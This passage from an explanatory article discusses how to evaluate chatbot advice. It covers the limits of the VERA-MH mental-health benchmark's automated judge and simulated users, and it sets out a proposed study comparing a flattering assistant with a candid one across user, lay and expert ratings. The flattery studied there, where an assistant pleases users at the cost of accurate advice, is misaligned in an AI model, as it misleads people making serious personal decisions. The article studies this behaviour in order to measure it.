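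The judge also doesn't always match the clinicians' consensus, which is its target. Bentley and colleagues tested four language models as the judge, and these caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that the consensus rated "High Potential for Harm". A developer who made passing VERA-MH a requirement for release would still need clinicians to read some of the conversations that passed.

Real users have little influence on the result. People with experience of suicidal thoughts could comment on the rubric, but a language model plays the user, and clinicians rated the realism of its communication only 2.9 out of 5. Belli and colleagues told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many left in apparent frustration. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues worried that a safe but cold answer makes people close the chat. The ratings could miss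 this problem because they don't count the simulated users' exits.

### A design that separates the causes

To find out why users and experts disagree, researchers would need several kinds of rating for the same conversations. Suppose 300 people ask for personal advice, and the researchers randomly assign half of them to a flattering assistant and half to a candid one. Users rate the conversation immediately and again some weeks later. Lay readers and a panel of experts then rate the transcript, using the same questions and scale. The table shows invented average ratings out of 5.

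| Who rates the conversation | Flattering | Candid | Preference for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at once | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| The user, some weeks later | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Lay readers | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
| Expert panel | 3.1 | 3.7 | −0.6 |

The preference for flattery falls by 1.0 point between the first row and the last, and each step down the table accounts for part of the fall:

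1.0 = 0.2 (time) + 0.3 (involvement) + 0.5 (expertise)

The researchers can attribute a change between a user's two ratings to time alone only if the user has learned nothing new in between, so they could ask a random half of the users for the second rating after only a few days.

To isolate the effect of taking part in the conversation, the researchers should compare lay readers' ratings with the user's later rating, because the readers and the user are then all looking back at a finished conversation. Using the user's first rating would mix the effect of taking part with the effect of time. Showing half of the lay readers a short background note from the user would reveal how much of the gap between their ratings and the user's comes from missing information.

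Lay readers and experts read the same transcript, and none of them took part in the conversation, so comparing their judgements isolates the effect of expertise. The result might differ for experts judging answers to their own questions, since a counsellor asking about their own marriage may enjoy flattery as much as a lay user would.

One expert's scores would be too noisy. The panel needs about nine experts for a fairly reliable average, assuming they agree about as much as psychiatrists and counselling experts have in studies. Researchers can also see from a panel whether a middling average means that all the experts were lukewarm or that some approved and others were alarmed. If the experts rated some conversations twice, the researchers could separate lasting differences of opinion from noise.

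Even 300 conversations might be too few. Two groups of 150 can reliably reveal a difference of at least about 0.33 standard deviations, by the 16/*d*² rule of thumb. If the changes in users' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, detecting the 0.2-point effect of time would take about 400 conversations in each group.

Naveed and Fain used parts of this design, but participants rated the assistant only during the study session and a language model did the grading, so the results can't separate these three causes.

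### What to do when verdicts conflict

Averages can explain why users and experts differ, but a test set also needs a verdict on each answer. Raters should therefore give a reason with every score, so evaluators can tell which part of the answer the rater objects to.

| Conflict | What to check | Which verdict to use |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves at once but not later | Whether the outcome revealed a fault in the answer or was bad luck | The later verdict, if the answer was at fault |
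| The user approves both times, but all the outsiders object | Whether the user left out relevant background | The outsiders' revised verdict on facts and fairness, after they read the background |
| The user and lay readers approve, but experts object | Whether the objection concerns a fact, a risk or a professional custom | The experts' verdict on facts and risks |
| Experts approve, but the user doesn't | Whether the answer was confusing, cold or off the point | The user's verdict on clarity and comfort, and the experts' on safety |
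| The experts disagree with one another | Whether they still disagree after seeing the same background | No single verdict; mark the case as contested |

When a panel disagrees about a case, evaluators could accept any answer that a substantial part of the panel considers appropriate, or leave the case out of the pass mark and report how many such cases there were. They shouldn't average the panel's judgements and train an automated judge to reproduce the result. If only one expert sees a danger, the others should read that expert's reason before outvoting it, because it may identify something they missed, such as a drug interaction.

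### What the design would cost

Conversations about illness or marriage contain private details about users and other people who never agreed to take part. Removing names may not protect their privacy, since the story itself can identify someone. If researchers remove more of the story, they also remove context that outsiders need to judge the answer.

Some users won't return for the second rating. If 30% dropped out, 210 conversations would remain, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would rise from 0.33 to 0.39 standard deviations. People who regret following the advice might also be less willing to discuss it again. The researchers should calculate all four averages from the same conversations and check whether the users who dropped out had given unusual first ratings.

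If nine experts each reviewed the same 300 conversations and spent ten minutes on each one, the work would take 450 hours in total. Belli and colleagues estimate that a VERA-MH evaluation of one provider costs about $220. A developer could pay for a large panel once and use its verdicts to check a cheaper automated judge, but would have to repeat the check as models and professional advice changed.

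The hardest problem is deliberately giving people flattering advice. An ethics board approved Naveed and Fain's study, and their participants discussed public policy or wrote practice emails, so bad advice could do little damage. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner has much more to lose. Researchers could exclude people in crisis, filter out dangerous replies and explain the flattery afterwards. But if they explain it before the second rating, they can no longer measure the effect of time alone, and if they wait, participants may act on the advice for weeks.

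Using simulated users would avoid this risk, but they can't live with the advice and later reconsider it. Researchers could also study conversations that people have already had with an ordinary assistant, which would expose nobody to extra flattery. But these studies would lack random assignment, and people who receive flattering answers may differ from those who receive candid ones.
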